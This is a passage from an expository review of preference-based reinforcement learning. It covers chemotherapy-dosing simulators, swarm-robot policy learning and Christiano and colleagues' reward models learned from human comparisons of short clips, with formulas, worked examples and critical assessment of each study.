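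For the cancer task, Fürnkranz and colleagues trained on 1,000 virtual patients and tested on 200 others. Any fixed dose that did better than another on toxicity did worse on tumour size. No random mixture of the fixed doses could match the learned policy's combination of average toxicity and tumour size, whereas choosing a dose at random each month did worse than some mixtures. The learned policy also had a significantly lower death rate than the fixed and random doses. However, neither paper compared it with a policy trained on the −60 reward.

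The method would be hard to use outside a simulator, because nobody can return a real patient to last month's condition and try another dose. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a simulator a strong prerequisite. They also leave open when local preferences between actions are enough to recover the best overall policy. Reinforcement learning in cancer care still depends on reliable simulators and careful clinical validation, according to the review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (2026). Numerical rewards also remain in use. The agent in *Double Q‐Learning for Intelligent Multi‐Drug Scheduling in Cancer Chemotherapy Optimisation* (2026) receives one after every action.

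### Racing whole policies against each other

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, used the same simulator to compare entire policies rather than single doses. (Akrour and colleagues had also used it, in 2012, to test APRIL, a method designed to reduce the number of questions the judge must answer.) In the 2014 paper, each policy calculates the dose from a weighted sum of tumour size and toxicity, so the search is for good weights. An evolutionary algorithm generates seven policies, keeps the best three, generates new ones from them, and repeats. It needs only a ranking of the candidates, not numerical rewards.

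To produce the ranking, the algorithm simulates patients under each policy and compares their histories using the rule of Cheng and colleagues. One policy beats another if a random history from the first is more likely to be the better of the two than the worse. The algorithm estimates this probability from n histories per policy, counting each incomparable pair as half a win for both sides. For a single comparison, the true value lies within

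$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 histories per policy and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.14, so an estimate of 0.65 would be enough to conclude that the first policy is better. The full algorithm uses wider margins because it makes many comparisons at once. The procedure is called racing because it stops testing a policy's place in the top three as soon as the result is clear, which saves simulations for the closer contests.

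Counting wins can produce cycles. Suppose nine outcomes are ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and policy A leads to 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B to 1, 6 or 8, and C to 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore rank each policy by how many others it beats, though all three tie in this example.

Each learning method ran 100 times, with up to 10,000 simulated treatments per run, and the resulting policies were tested on 300 virtual patients. Two of the methods were trained on the numerical reward. No other method beat the preference-based search on toxicity, tumour size and death rate all at once. One of the reward-based methods learned fastest, but the preference-based methods had better survival rates during the first 4,000 treatments.

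So many patients died in this experiment that the comparisons carried little information. If 80% of patients die, at least 64% of pairs are incomparable because both patients died. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore reran the experiment with a less deadly simulated disease. This time the two preference-based methods had the best survival rates, even though they earned no more reward than fixed or random doses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest that the reward did not express the real objective. That seems right for this reward, but they did not test whether a larger penalty for death would have closed the gap.

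### Three things to learn from preferences

Wirth and colleagues classify PbRL algorithms by what they learn from the comparisons: a policy, a preference model or a utility function.

The evolutionary search learns a policy directly and needs no explanation of why one policy beats another. But it needs new comparisons for every new pair of policies, which would take a lot of time if a person were the judge.

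Preference-based policy iteration learns a preference model, which predicts which of two actions is better in a given state. The model can generalize to unseen states, and its rankings of actions determine the policy.

A utility function, such as the reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, gives behaviour a numerical score. With scores, one outcome must be better than, worse than or equal to another, so they can't represent patients A, B and C above, where A did better than B but C can't be compared with either.

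### A small chance of death

Ordering outcomes avoids the arbitrary −60. But rankings alone don't determine whether a gamble is worth taking, as Knox and colleagues' prize example showed, so a doctor can't use them alone to decide how much risk of death to accept for a likely cure.

The formal framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues often leaves two policies unranked. It ranks one policy above another only if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to produce that outcome or something better. Suppose a standard treatment always leaves a stable tumour, while a stronger drug cures 99 patients in 100 and kills the other. The stronger drug is more likely to produce a cure, but the standard treatment is more likely to produce at least a stable tumour, so neither ranks above the other. The result would be the same if the drug killed only one patient in a million.

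The two algorithms reach a decision by counting how often each option wins, ignoring by how much. Under the rule of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the stronger drug beats the standard treatment as long as it kills fewer than half of the patients. In preference-based policy iteration, eight wins out of ten are enough to prefer an option if the sign test is one-sided. A dose that killed two simulated patients in ten could therefore rank above one that killed nobody, if the other eight patients did slightly better.

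The −60 reward for death can permit almost as much risk as counting wins. The bonus of 15 applies in every month without a tumour, so three such months are worth 45 points. If we ignore the smaller rewards, a treatment that either earns these 45 points or kills the patient breaks even with one that earns nothing when the risk of death is 45 / 105, or about 43%. A designer who finds that unacceptable can lower the break-even risk to about 0.7% by changing −60 to −6,000, but counting wins offers no such adjustment.

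Most of the virtual patients in both of Busa-Fekete and colleagues' experiments died, but the preference-based policies generally had lower death rates than the policies they were compared with. Their death rates were probably lower because changing the dose usually improves either toxicity or tumour size at the expense of the other, so most pairs of survivors cannot be ranked. The usable comparisons would then mostly be between a patient who lived and one who died. A treatment that improved both measures but occasionally killed a patient would be a harder test of the preference-based approach.

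An infinite penalty for death would not solve the problem. Wirth and colleagues point out that it breaks standard algorithms, and in this simulator every dose carries some risk, so every policy would have an expected return of minus infinity. They suggest that comparisons involving dangerous behaviour might need extra weight, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and all the methods they surveyed weighted every comparison equally.

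Fürnkranz and colleagues reply that trading one criterion against another is always difficult, especially in medicine, and that incomparable outcomes only reduce the number of training examples. But the agent still has to choose a dose, and the label ranker always produces a complete ranking. The classifiers' votes therefore determine the trade-off, although nobody has decided how it should be made.

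In 2010, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, who were also working on the analysis of clinical trials, kept several reward functions separate and computed every action that no other action beats on all of them. A doctor and patient could then choose from that list. Researchers could also ask the judge to compare treatments with stated chances of death. A patient who is indifferent between the standard treatment and a drug that cures 98% of patients and kills 2% treats the loss from death as 49 times the gain from a cure.

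## Swarm robots: preferences over behaviour nobody can demonstrate

Preference-based policy iteration needs an accurate simulator, and someone had already written a reward function for the chemotherapy task. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, the other group that introduced PbRL in 2011, could count on neither. Their paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, started from swarm robotics, in which many small and sometimes unreliable robots accomplish something together although each responds only to what its own sensors detect. Symbrion, a European project on robots that dock with one another to form larger ones, partly funded their work.

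### One goal for the swarm, one program for each robot

A designer usually states the goal for the whole swarm, such as exploring a building, but has to program the individual robots. A reward function for one robot would have to score each move by its contribution to the group, which nobody knows in advance. Akrour and colleagues compare the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony achieves a given task. An observer may easily see which of two colonies gathers more food without knowing what a single ant should do when it meets a pebble.

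Demonstration is also difficult, because a person can hardly take the place of a robot that perceives the world through eight infrared sensors, and usually doesn't know which individual behaviour to demonstrate. Simulating a swarm is hard too. The computation required grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences make real robots behave differently from one another. Akrour and colleagues therefore assumed only that a robot could show its behaviour and that a judge could tell better behaviour from worse.

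A year earlier, Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, had tried to do without a judge altogether. They scored a robot by the variety of its experience, using the entropy

$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time that the robot spends with sensor and motor readings of type i. A robot that sits still in one spot has only one type of reading and scores 0, while a robot that divides its time equally among four types scores ln 4, or about 1.39. This made robots explore mazes, but it gave them no particular task, and a robot could also score well by dancing in front of a wall. The 2011 method kept this way of describing behaviour and added a judge to say which behaviour was wanted.

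### From sensor readings to a score

Preference-based policy learning repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy for a fixed number of time steps.
2. The judge ranks the policy against those demonstrated earlier.
3. The algorithm uses the ranking to fit a formula that estimates the return of any policy.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them with the formula, and chooses one to demonstrate next.

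The formula requires a description of each policy. In the experiments, a policy was a small neural network whose 121 weights determined how sensor readings became wheel speeds. The weights describe a policy poorly, because a tiny change in them can make the robot turn right instead of left at an obstacle and end up somewhere else. The judge sees only the robot's behaviour, so Akrour and colleagues described each policy by that instead.

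At every time step, the robot records ten numbers from its eight sensors and two motors. The algorithm keeps a list of typical readings, called sensorimotor states. If a new reading differs from every state on the list by more than a threshold ε in at least one of the ten numbers, the algorithm adds it as a new state. A policy's *behavioural representation*, μ, is the share of time the robot spends in each state. The algorithm doesn't need information about what the states mean or how far the robot is from its target. With the threshold used in the experiments, the list stayed below 1,000 states.

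The estimated return is a weighted sum of these shares, w · μ, with one weight for each state. A ranking support vector machine finds the weights by solving

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum \xi_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_i - w\cdot\mu_j \ge 1-\xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij}\ge 0$$

for every pair in which the judge ranks policy i above policy j. The preferred policy should score at least 1 point more. Where it doesn't, ξ measures the shortfall, and C sets how heavily shortfalls count against the aim of keeping the weights small.

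Suppose there are three states: turning beside a wall, crossing open floor and following a wall. One policy spends 50%, 50% and 0% of its time in these states, and another spends 20%, 50% and 30%. If the judge prefers the second and C is large, the weights are −1.67, 0 and 1.67. The two policies score −0.83 and 0.17, exactly 1 point apart. A new policy that spends 40% of its time crossing open floor and 60% following walls scores 1.0, so the robot can tell that this policy is promising without asking the judge.

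The weights work much like rewards for being in a state, but unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the formula doesn't give a probability that the judge will choose one policy over another. The weights can also fall as learning proceeds. A state that distinguished the better of two poor policies may have little weight once the robot has found good ones.

To find new policies, the robot makes seven randomly altered copies of its current network, runs each one, keeps the best and repeats. In the maze experiment it did this for ten rounds, so it made 70 trial runs for each policy it showed the judge. States that the robot has never visited have a weight of zero, which gives it no reason to look for them. The search therefore adds a bonus for being different from earlier policies. The difference between two policies is

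$$\Delta = \frac{a+b-c}{\sqrt{(a+c)(b+c)}}$$

where a and b are the numbers of states that only the first or only the second policy visits, and c is the number that both visit. Two policies that visit the same states have a difference of −1, and two that visit equally many states with none in common have a difference of 2. The bonus for a new policy depends on the earlier policy it most resembles. The algorithm increases the weight of the bonus when a new policy improves on the last one and reduces it otherwise.

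### A maze and a pair of robots

Akrour and colleagues used a program to simulate the judge and averaged their results over 41 runs. In the first robot experiment, one robot had to cross a maze within 2,000 time steps. Its sensors reached only 6 cm, so all places far from a wall looked alike to it. The simulated judge preferred the policy that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and declared a tie when the difference was small.

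The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. It needed 140 without the learned estimate, when the judge assessed every candidate. The estimate helped only when it was based on the robot's behaviour; an estimate based on the 121 network weights was no faster than having none. Searching only for new behaviour also did poorly in the maze, although it had beaten the preference-based method on a 4 × 4 grid, where there was much less to search.

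The second experiment required two robots to explore an arena together. Both robots ran the same policy from different random starting positions. The simulated judge counted the tiles that either robot explored while the two were close together, and preferred the policy with the higher count. This was hard to learn because most policies let the robots drift apart, and each robot's sensors could barely distinguish the other robot from an obstacle. The learned estimate reduced the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about ten.

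The two robots shared a policy, so the algorithm had only one policy to rank and never had to work out which robot deserved credit for a good result. A program could also compute a usable reward by counting the tiles, so the experiment did not test the method on a goal that only a person could recognise.

The experiments also did not meet the aim of learning without a simulator. Akrour and colleagues ran all of them in Roborobo, a simulator they chose so that others could reproduce the results. On a physical robot, 39 demonstrations in the maze would have required about 2,700 unattended trial runs. 39 demonstrations can also require many more than 39 comparisons, because the judge has to find each new policy's place in a growing ranking.

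### Demonstrating for a swarm after all

Later research has weakened the premise that nobody can demonstrate swarm behaviour. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) asked for demonstrations of what the swarm should achieve instead of how each robot should act. A user marks where the robots should end up, and inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective from those positions. They tested this on four missions for 20 e-pucks (small two-wheeled research robots), including gathering on a black spot and spreading out while avoiding forbidden areas. In simulation, the robots did about as well as those designed with the true objective, but the method used 50 times as many simulation runs. The method works only for missions that can be described by the robots' final positions.

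In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) let a person direct three simulated robots with commands such as "come here" or "leave". In a foraging task, where the robots carried virtual items between two zones, the human demonstrations usually scored more than 150, while no run of the policies trained on a hand-written reward reached 100. But robots trained to imitate the human demonstrations learned only to move faster, and still wandered at random. The person could see the whole arena, while each robot had only its own limited sensors.

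Preference-based policy learning avoids this mismatch because the robots produce every behaviour the judge sees, so they can perform the one the judge prefers. But the judge can only choose among behaviours that the search finds. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) address this by using human feedback to learn which swarm behaviours count as similar, and then searching for different ones. In simulation, this found a richer set of behaviours than earlier methods, and the person didn't need to know beforehand what was possible.

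### Choosing the most useful question

After the two-robot experiment, Akrour and colleagues tried to reduce the judge's work and tested their ideas on single-agent tasks. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had the judge compare each new behaviour only with the best one so far, so each new behaviour required just one question. They also replaced the bonus for being different with a more principled way of choosing which behaviours to show the judge.

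Many sets of weights usually fit the judge's past answers. Let u be the description of a new behaviour and u* that of the current best. APRIL is based on the *expected utility of selection*, which averages over all the weights w that are consistent with those answers:

$$EUS(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max(w\cdot u,\; w\cdot u^*)\right]$$

The formula takes the higher of the two scores because the judge will keep whichever behaviour is better. Suppose the current best behaviour scores 5 under every plausible weighting. A cautious variation would score 5.5 under all of them, while a more unusual behaviour would score 9 under half of them and 1 under the other half. The unusual behaviour has a lower average score, 5, but its expected utility of selection is (9 + 5) / 2 = 7, compared with 5.5 for the cautious one. APRIL would show the unusual behaviour, since a failure would use up only one question.

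Averaging over all consistent weights takes too much computation when there are many states. APRIL instead fits the ranking support vector machine twice for each trajectory it considers, once as if the judge had preferred the new behaviour and once as if the judge had preferred the old one. This gives two sets of weights, w⁺ and w⁻, and the approximation

$$AEUS(u) = \frac{1}{F^+}\,w^+\cdot u + \frac{1}{F^-}\,w^-\cdot u^*$$

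F⁺ and F⁻ are the minimum values of the support vector machine's objective. A high value means the assumed answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, so APRIL treats that answer as less likely. When a policy's behaviour varies from run to run, APRIL averages the result over several trajectories.

Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on mountain car, the valley task from Fürnkranz and colleagues' experiments, and on a 12-month version of the cancer simulation, averaging results over 101 runs. Inverse reinforcement learning started with an expert demonstration and found an optimal policy after about seven rounds in the car task and two in the cancer task. APRIL had no demonstration and matched it after about 15 comparisons in both tasks. A standard evolutionary search did not match them in either task.

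Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, concluded that demonstrating the target behaviour is worth roughly 15 comparisons, each of which gives one bit of feedback. But this estimate comes from two small tasks in which a program made the comparisons and the demonstration was the best of 1,000 trajectories. In the cancer task, the program preferred the treatment with the lower sum of final tumour size and toxicity. That rule weights the two equally, whereas Cheng and colleagues had deliberately avoided fixing a trade-off between them.

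### Real robots and fallible judges

APRIL assumed that the judge never made mistakes. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report that they could not ignore mistakes once they worked with a physical robot. The task was simplified docking, in which an e-puck with a camera had to approach a stationary robot whose lights were on. After each attempt, the judge compared it with the best so far, activating the e-puck's front sensors for better, the back sensors for worse, or the side sensors for neither.

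In each of the five runs, the robot learned to reach its target after five judgements. Akrour and colleagues had made the task considerably easier by reducing the camera image to 16 states by hand, defining five possible actions, and supplying a model of how the actions changed the state. They also acted as the judges, and still made mistakes. In one run, a wrong answer gave the "nothing in sight" state the highest weight, which misdirected the robot until the next comparison corrected the error.

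The new method allowed for such errors. Let z be the true advantage of one behaviour over another, and let δ be the largest advantage that the judge can still get wrong. The probability that the judge prefers the first behaviour is then

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\delta}\quad\text{if } |z|<\delta$$

and 1 or 0 if the advantage is larger than δ in either direction. If δ is 1, a behaviour with an advantage of 0.5 wins the comparison 75% of the time. Since nobody knows δ, the algorithm treats every value from 0 to an upper limit M as equally likely, which gives

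$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\ln\frac{M}{|z|}\right)$$

for advantages smaller than M. With M = 1, an advantage of 0.25 leads to the right answer about 80% of the time. The algorithm also allows δ to differ between comparisons. With a single fixed δ, one unusually large mistake could prevent it from ever identifying what the judge wants.

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, presented this approach as a way for people to program computers without much expertise. They ranked methods by how much expertise the user needs. Assigning a reward to every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution and then correcting the agent's attempts, while comparing two attempts requires the least.

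The tasks again required few comparisons. Balancing a pole on a cart took two on average, and keeping a simulated bicycle upright took about 15. A Nao humanoid robot learned simple movements, such as raising a hand, in 10 comparisons when the task had 13 states and 24 when it had 20 states. These figures include only the judge's comparisons. For the pole task, the algorithm also used 33,000 recorded transitions to learn how the cart and pole behave.

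Akrour and colleagues then varied two things in a simulated grid world: how error-prone the judge was, and how error-prone the algorithm assumed the judge to be. When the algorithm underestimated the judge's competence, the judge made more errors, even though its actual competence was the same. The algorithm learned more slowly, so it kept presenting poor behaviours that were hard to tell apart. When the algorithm correctly assumed that the judge was competent, it soon offered clearer choices, which the judge answered more reliably. The early comparisons mattered most, because poor initial behaviour led to errors, which led to more poor behaviour.

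This line of work was applied to real robots, but only one at a time, and in 2013 Sebag and colleagues still listed swarms as future research. Richer sensors were another obstacle. Akrour and colleagues had named the exponential growth in sensorimotor states as the clusters become finer as the main limitation of their 2011 method, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Deep neural networks can learn rewards from such images, but Akrour (2024) says in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* that they need 500 comparisons or more, orders of magnitude above the earlier methods that chose their questions actively.

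## Atari games and simulated robots: learning a reward from short clips

Akrour and colleagues had the judge compare whole demonstrations, which can take a long time to watch. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had the judge compare much shorter snippets of behaviour, some only 10 time steps long. Both snippets in a pair begin in the same state, and the judge picks the one closer to what they want.

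Wilson and colleagues did not estimate a reward. They estimated the judge's target policy, meaning the policy the judge would like the agent to follow. Let d(ξ) be the expected distance between a snippet ξ and what the target policy would have done from the same starting state, adding up the differences in states and actions at each step. The probability that the judge prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ is

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = F\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_2) - d(\xi_1)}{\sigma}\right)$$

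where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ sets how often the judge errs. If σ is 1 and the snippets lie 2 and 3 units from the target, the judge picks the closer one 84% of the time. Bayes' rule turns the answers into a probability for every possible target policy.

The algorithm can then choose the question whose answer would change those probabilities most. On mountain car, 50 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones. The choice of question made little difference on two other tasks, keeping a bicycle upright and swinging a two-link robot called the acrobot into a handstand. For the acrobot, 25 random questions were enough.

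Wilson and colleagues had a program give all the answers by comparing the short clips with a target policy they had designed by hand. Their method also needed a simulator that could start from any state and a short list of hand-picked features of that state. Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips but did not need to start from arbitrary states or pick features by hand. They worked with simulated robots that have dozens of degrees of freedom, and with Atari games that the agent plays from the screen image.

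### Three processes and an ensemble

Their system splits the usual PbRL cycle into three processes that run at the same time. The first trains the agent, the second sends pairs of recent clips to the judge, and the third fits the reward model, a neural network, to the judge's answers.

The processes run at the same time, so the agent keeps practising while the judge decides. Each clip lasts one to two seconds, and the two clips in a pair usually begin in different states. The judge can choose either clip, call a tie, or say that the clips can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. The system asks questions often at first and less often as training goes on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the questions are about clips of an untrained agent moving at random.

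The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the system averages their normalised outputs. The system also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the judge. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, uses each network to predict which clip the judge will prefer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. For example, if the three networks give the first clip in a pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, the system chooses that pair over one for which all three predict 50%, because the predictions for the second pair don't vary.

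Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley–Terry model. The plain formula implies that a judge almost never gets an obvious comparison wrong, but people press the wrong key or lose concentration however obvious the answer is. The system therefore assumes that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. If P is the usual probability, the adjusted one is

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

Suppose the reward model scores one clip 10 points above the other, and the judge picks the lower one. Under the plain formula, this answer has a probability of about 0.00005, and the slope of the loss has a magnitude of almost 1, the largest possible. Under the adjusted formula, the probability is 0.05 and the slope is less than 0.001, so a single mistaken answer barely affects the reward model.

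Since a random guess is right half the time, the assumption amounts to a 5% error rate on obvious pairs, plus the usual mistakes on close ones. This is at least compatible with the later results in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), where experts who compared clips in pairs made errors in 12.8% of their answers, close pairs included.

### Removing hints from the environment

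An environment can reveal the goal even when it provides no reward. In the standard version of many robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. Comparisons between equally long clips don't determine the zero point of the reward, so the learned rewards may happen to be mostly positive. The robot then learns to stay on its feet, even though no judge said that falling was bad, because longer episodes earn more total reward.

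Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these endings. In the robot tasks, they replaced them with a penalty in the hidden true reward, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, so it experienced one continuous episode. They also blacked out the score, and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro, because the reward model could have inferred the reward directly from them.

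The standard robot rewards penalise large motor forces, which a human judge can't see in a video, so the researchers removed that penalty.

### Results on fifteen known tasks

The eight robot tasks and seven Atari games all had existing reward functions. Christiano and colleagues hid these rewards from the agents trained on human comparisons and used them only to score those agents' results. They compared these agents with others trained on the true reward, and with others trained on answers from a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

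With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except in the Ant task, which requires a four-legged robot to run. Human answers did clearly better than simulated ones in that task.

The Atari results were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With simulated answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They approached its performance more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and did not match it on Space Invaders and Breakout, though they improved a lot. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers often produced about the same performance as 3,300 simulated ones. On Qbert, the agent trained on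 human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are hard to interpret in that game.

On Enduro, the human-trained agent beat the baseline, a standard algorithm that learned from the game's score. The baseline struggled because an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it almost never earns a point. The human judges rewarded any progress towards passing a car. However, an older algorithm that also learned from the score did about as well as the human-trained agent, so the gain was over a baseline that was weak on this game.

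Every human-feedback curve comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average three or five runs. This matters because training on a learned reward varied more from run to run than ordinary training did. One of the Hopper contractors did not follow the labelling schedule, which made progress on that task irregular. On two of the robot tasks, a researcher gave the answers because time was short.

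The contractors' instructions were much like a reward function in words. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors had to check first which robot's centre moved further to the right and then, if that was roughly equal, which was higher. For every game, they received a list of good and bad events. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a known goal to an agent, but not that they can be used to discover what somebody wants.

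The instructions also told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there. This pushes people towards adding up events, as the standard model assumes they do. The later finding that regret predicts people's choices better came from people given different instructions and a different task.

### The backflip

To test the method where no reward function existed, Christiano and colleagues taught a robot called Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an agent playing Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this.

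OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, compares the backflip with a reward function that the researchers took two hours to write:

$$r = \text{backward spin} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{motor power} + 0.05\,\text{backward speed})$$

The hand-written reward formula also produced a backflip, but the researchers described it as much less elegant. This is because the formula rewarded spinning, especially high up, but had no term for the landing. A judge who sees a robot crash after a good rotation can prefer the other clip. Writing the formula also required knowing which of the simulator's variables measures rotation, while the judge only needed to know what a backflip looks like.

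The evidence for all three new behaviours is informal. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the outcome from videos, with no measure of success. One attempt at writing a reward function is also a weak test of what a more patient designer could do.

Others have since obtained similar results. Matthew Rahtz independently reproduced the work in a project also called *learning from human preferences*. He trained an Enduro agent to stay alongside other cars in about two and a half hours, including an hour for the first 500 comparisons. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), six people with no experience of the simulator each had 30 minutes to teach Hopper a backflip by comparing clips, and the best of the resulting policies succeeded.

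### What the judge's time cost

Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. An Atari agent trained for 50 million time steps, which would take more than 900 hours to watch at normal speed. The clips in 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 of those steps, or about 0.55%.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day's computing about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of questions further would bring diminishing returns. This holds when labour is cheap and anyone can judge the task after playing a game for five minutes, but it would not hold if the judge were a doctor or an engineer. Later researchers have reduced the number of questions considerably.

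The calculation also assumes that experience is easy to generate. The backflip required about 70 hours of experience, which a simulator can produce much faster than real time but a physical robot cannot. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) raised this objection the same year, pointing out that the method needs a simulator to run in the background for around 10 million steps while the person gives feedback.

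### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues used simulated answers to test the system with one part removed at a time. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent performed badly. In Pong, it sometimes played endless rallies, avoiding losing points but never scoring.

Training on comparisons of single frames instead of clips also gave much worse results on the robot tasks, where matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. The reward model learns more from a longer clip than from a short one, but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to answer. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

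In some tasks, choosing the questions on which the networks disagreed most did worse than choosing them at random. Rahtz also found that training was more likely to succeed with random pairs, and he dropped the ensemble. He suggests this may be because the networks disagree most about strange clips, so the judge spends too little time on ordinary situations. Well-chosen questions helped enormously in Wilson and colleagues' mountain car task, but their algorithm estimated how much it would learn from each answer. Variance among three networks is a far cruder guide, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

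Rahtz also left out the 10% adjustment and the gradual reduction in questions, and still reached his goals. He wonders how much the reward model had to generalise, since the comparisons for Enduro cover nearly every position a car can take on the track. A network that had memorised them might do almost as well.

### Comparisons or scores?

People had trained agents with scores well before 2017. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict this signal for each action and always takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future rewards, because a good trainer has already considered where an action will lead. Because people need time to react, the algorithm spreads each signal over recent actions,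 which in mountain car were those taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but learned nothing in their first 100 games. Deep TAMER later extended the method to screen images. With 15 minutes of feedback, agents learned to play Atari Bowling, often better than their trainers. Several deep reinforcement learning methods still scored poorly after days of training. But Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling, and they had first trained the image-processing part of the network on random play.

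Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores mainly because they found that people gave comparisons much more consistently. This fits Knox and Stone's suspicion that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same move might earn approval in the first minute and disapproval in the tenth. A person comparing two clips does not have to remember a scale, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) cites psychological research in which relative judgements varied less than absolute ones, partly because a remembered scale shifts over time.

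The 2017 paper gives no measurements of human consistency. It tested scores by training the reward model to predict the exact true reward of each clip, which a program supplied. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than training on comparisons. On Atari, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than plus or minus signs, neither method was consistently better.

The likely reason is that the rewards differ greatly in size. Suppose three clips have rewards of 1, 2 and 100. Predicting 90 for the third adds 100 to the squared error, while swapping the first two adds only 2. The model therefore concentrates on the size of the largest reward and may neglect the order of the two poor clips, which is what an agent most needs to know early in training. The experiment shows that exact scores can be hard to learn from, but it did not test whether people can provide them.

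White and colleagues tested this on 20 people, each of whom spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs. On two robot tasks with a known reward, ratings did as well as comparisons or better. Participants made 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding, though they liked the two methods equally. Much of the difference in speed must come from watching one clip instead of two, since participants got through more clips a minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating. The study had only seven people per scored task, with large differences between them, so it is stronger evidence that ratings are workable than that they are better than comparisons.

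Experiments with simulated judges gave similar results. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons throughout. The most reliable was a score for a whole group of similar situations, which would be hard to collect from people. All the feedback came from programs that consulted the true reward, so the results don't reflect any advantage people may have in making comparisons.

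The most recent rating method borrows the main strength of comparisons. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, take one trajectory from each rating class, such as bad, neutral and good, and rank the three by their predicted returns. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\text{rank}_i - \text{rating}_i\right)^2$$

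If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks the trajectories 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The algorithm uses a smoothed version of the ranks so the reward model can learn from small changes. Only the order of the ratings matters, so the model doesn't have to reproduce arbitrary numbers. The rating classes can also change during training, in case the judges' standards rise.

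With simulated judges, this method matched or beat earlier rating methods and comparison-based ones on standard robot tasks. In a study with people, it beat White and colleagues' method. The case for comparisons over raw numerical scores still holds, but rating clips in a few ordered categories seems to work at least as well as comparing them.

### How feedback can beat the reward it imitates

An agent trained on comparisons can outscore one trained on the true reward, even though the score measures only the true reward. A judge's better idea of good behavior doesn't count toward that score, so feedback can give an advantage only by making the same goal easier to learn, as reward shaping does.

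In Ant, the simplest case, the contractors' first instruction was to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The written reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective, so some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.
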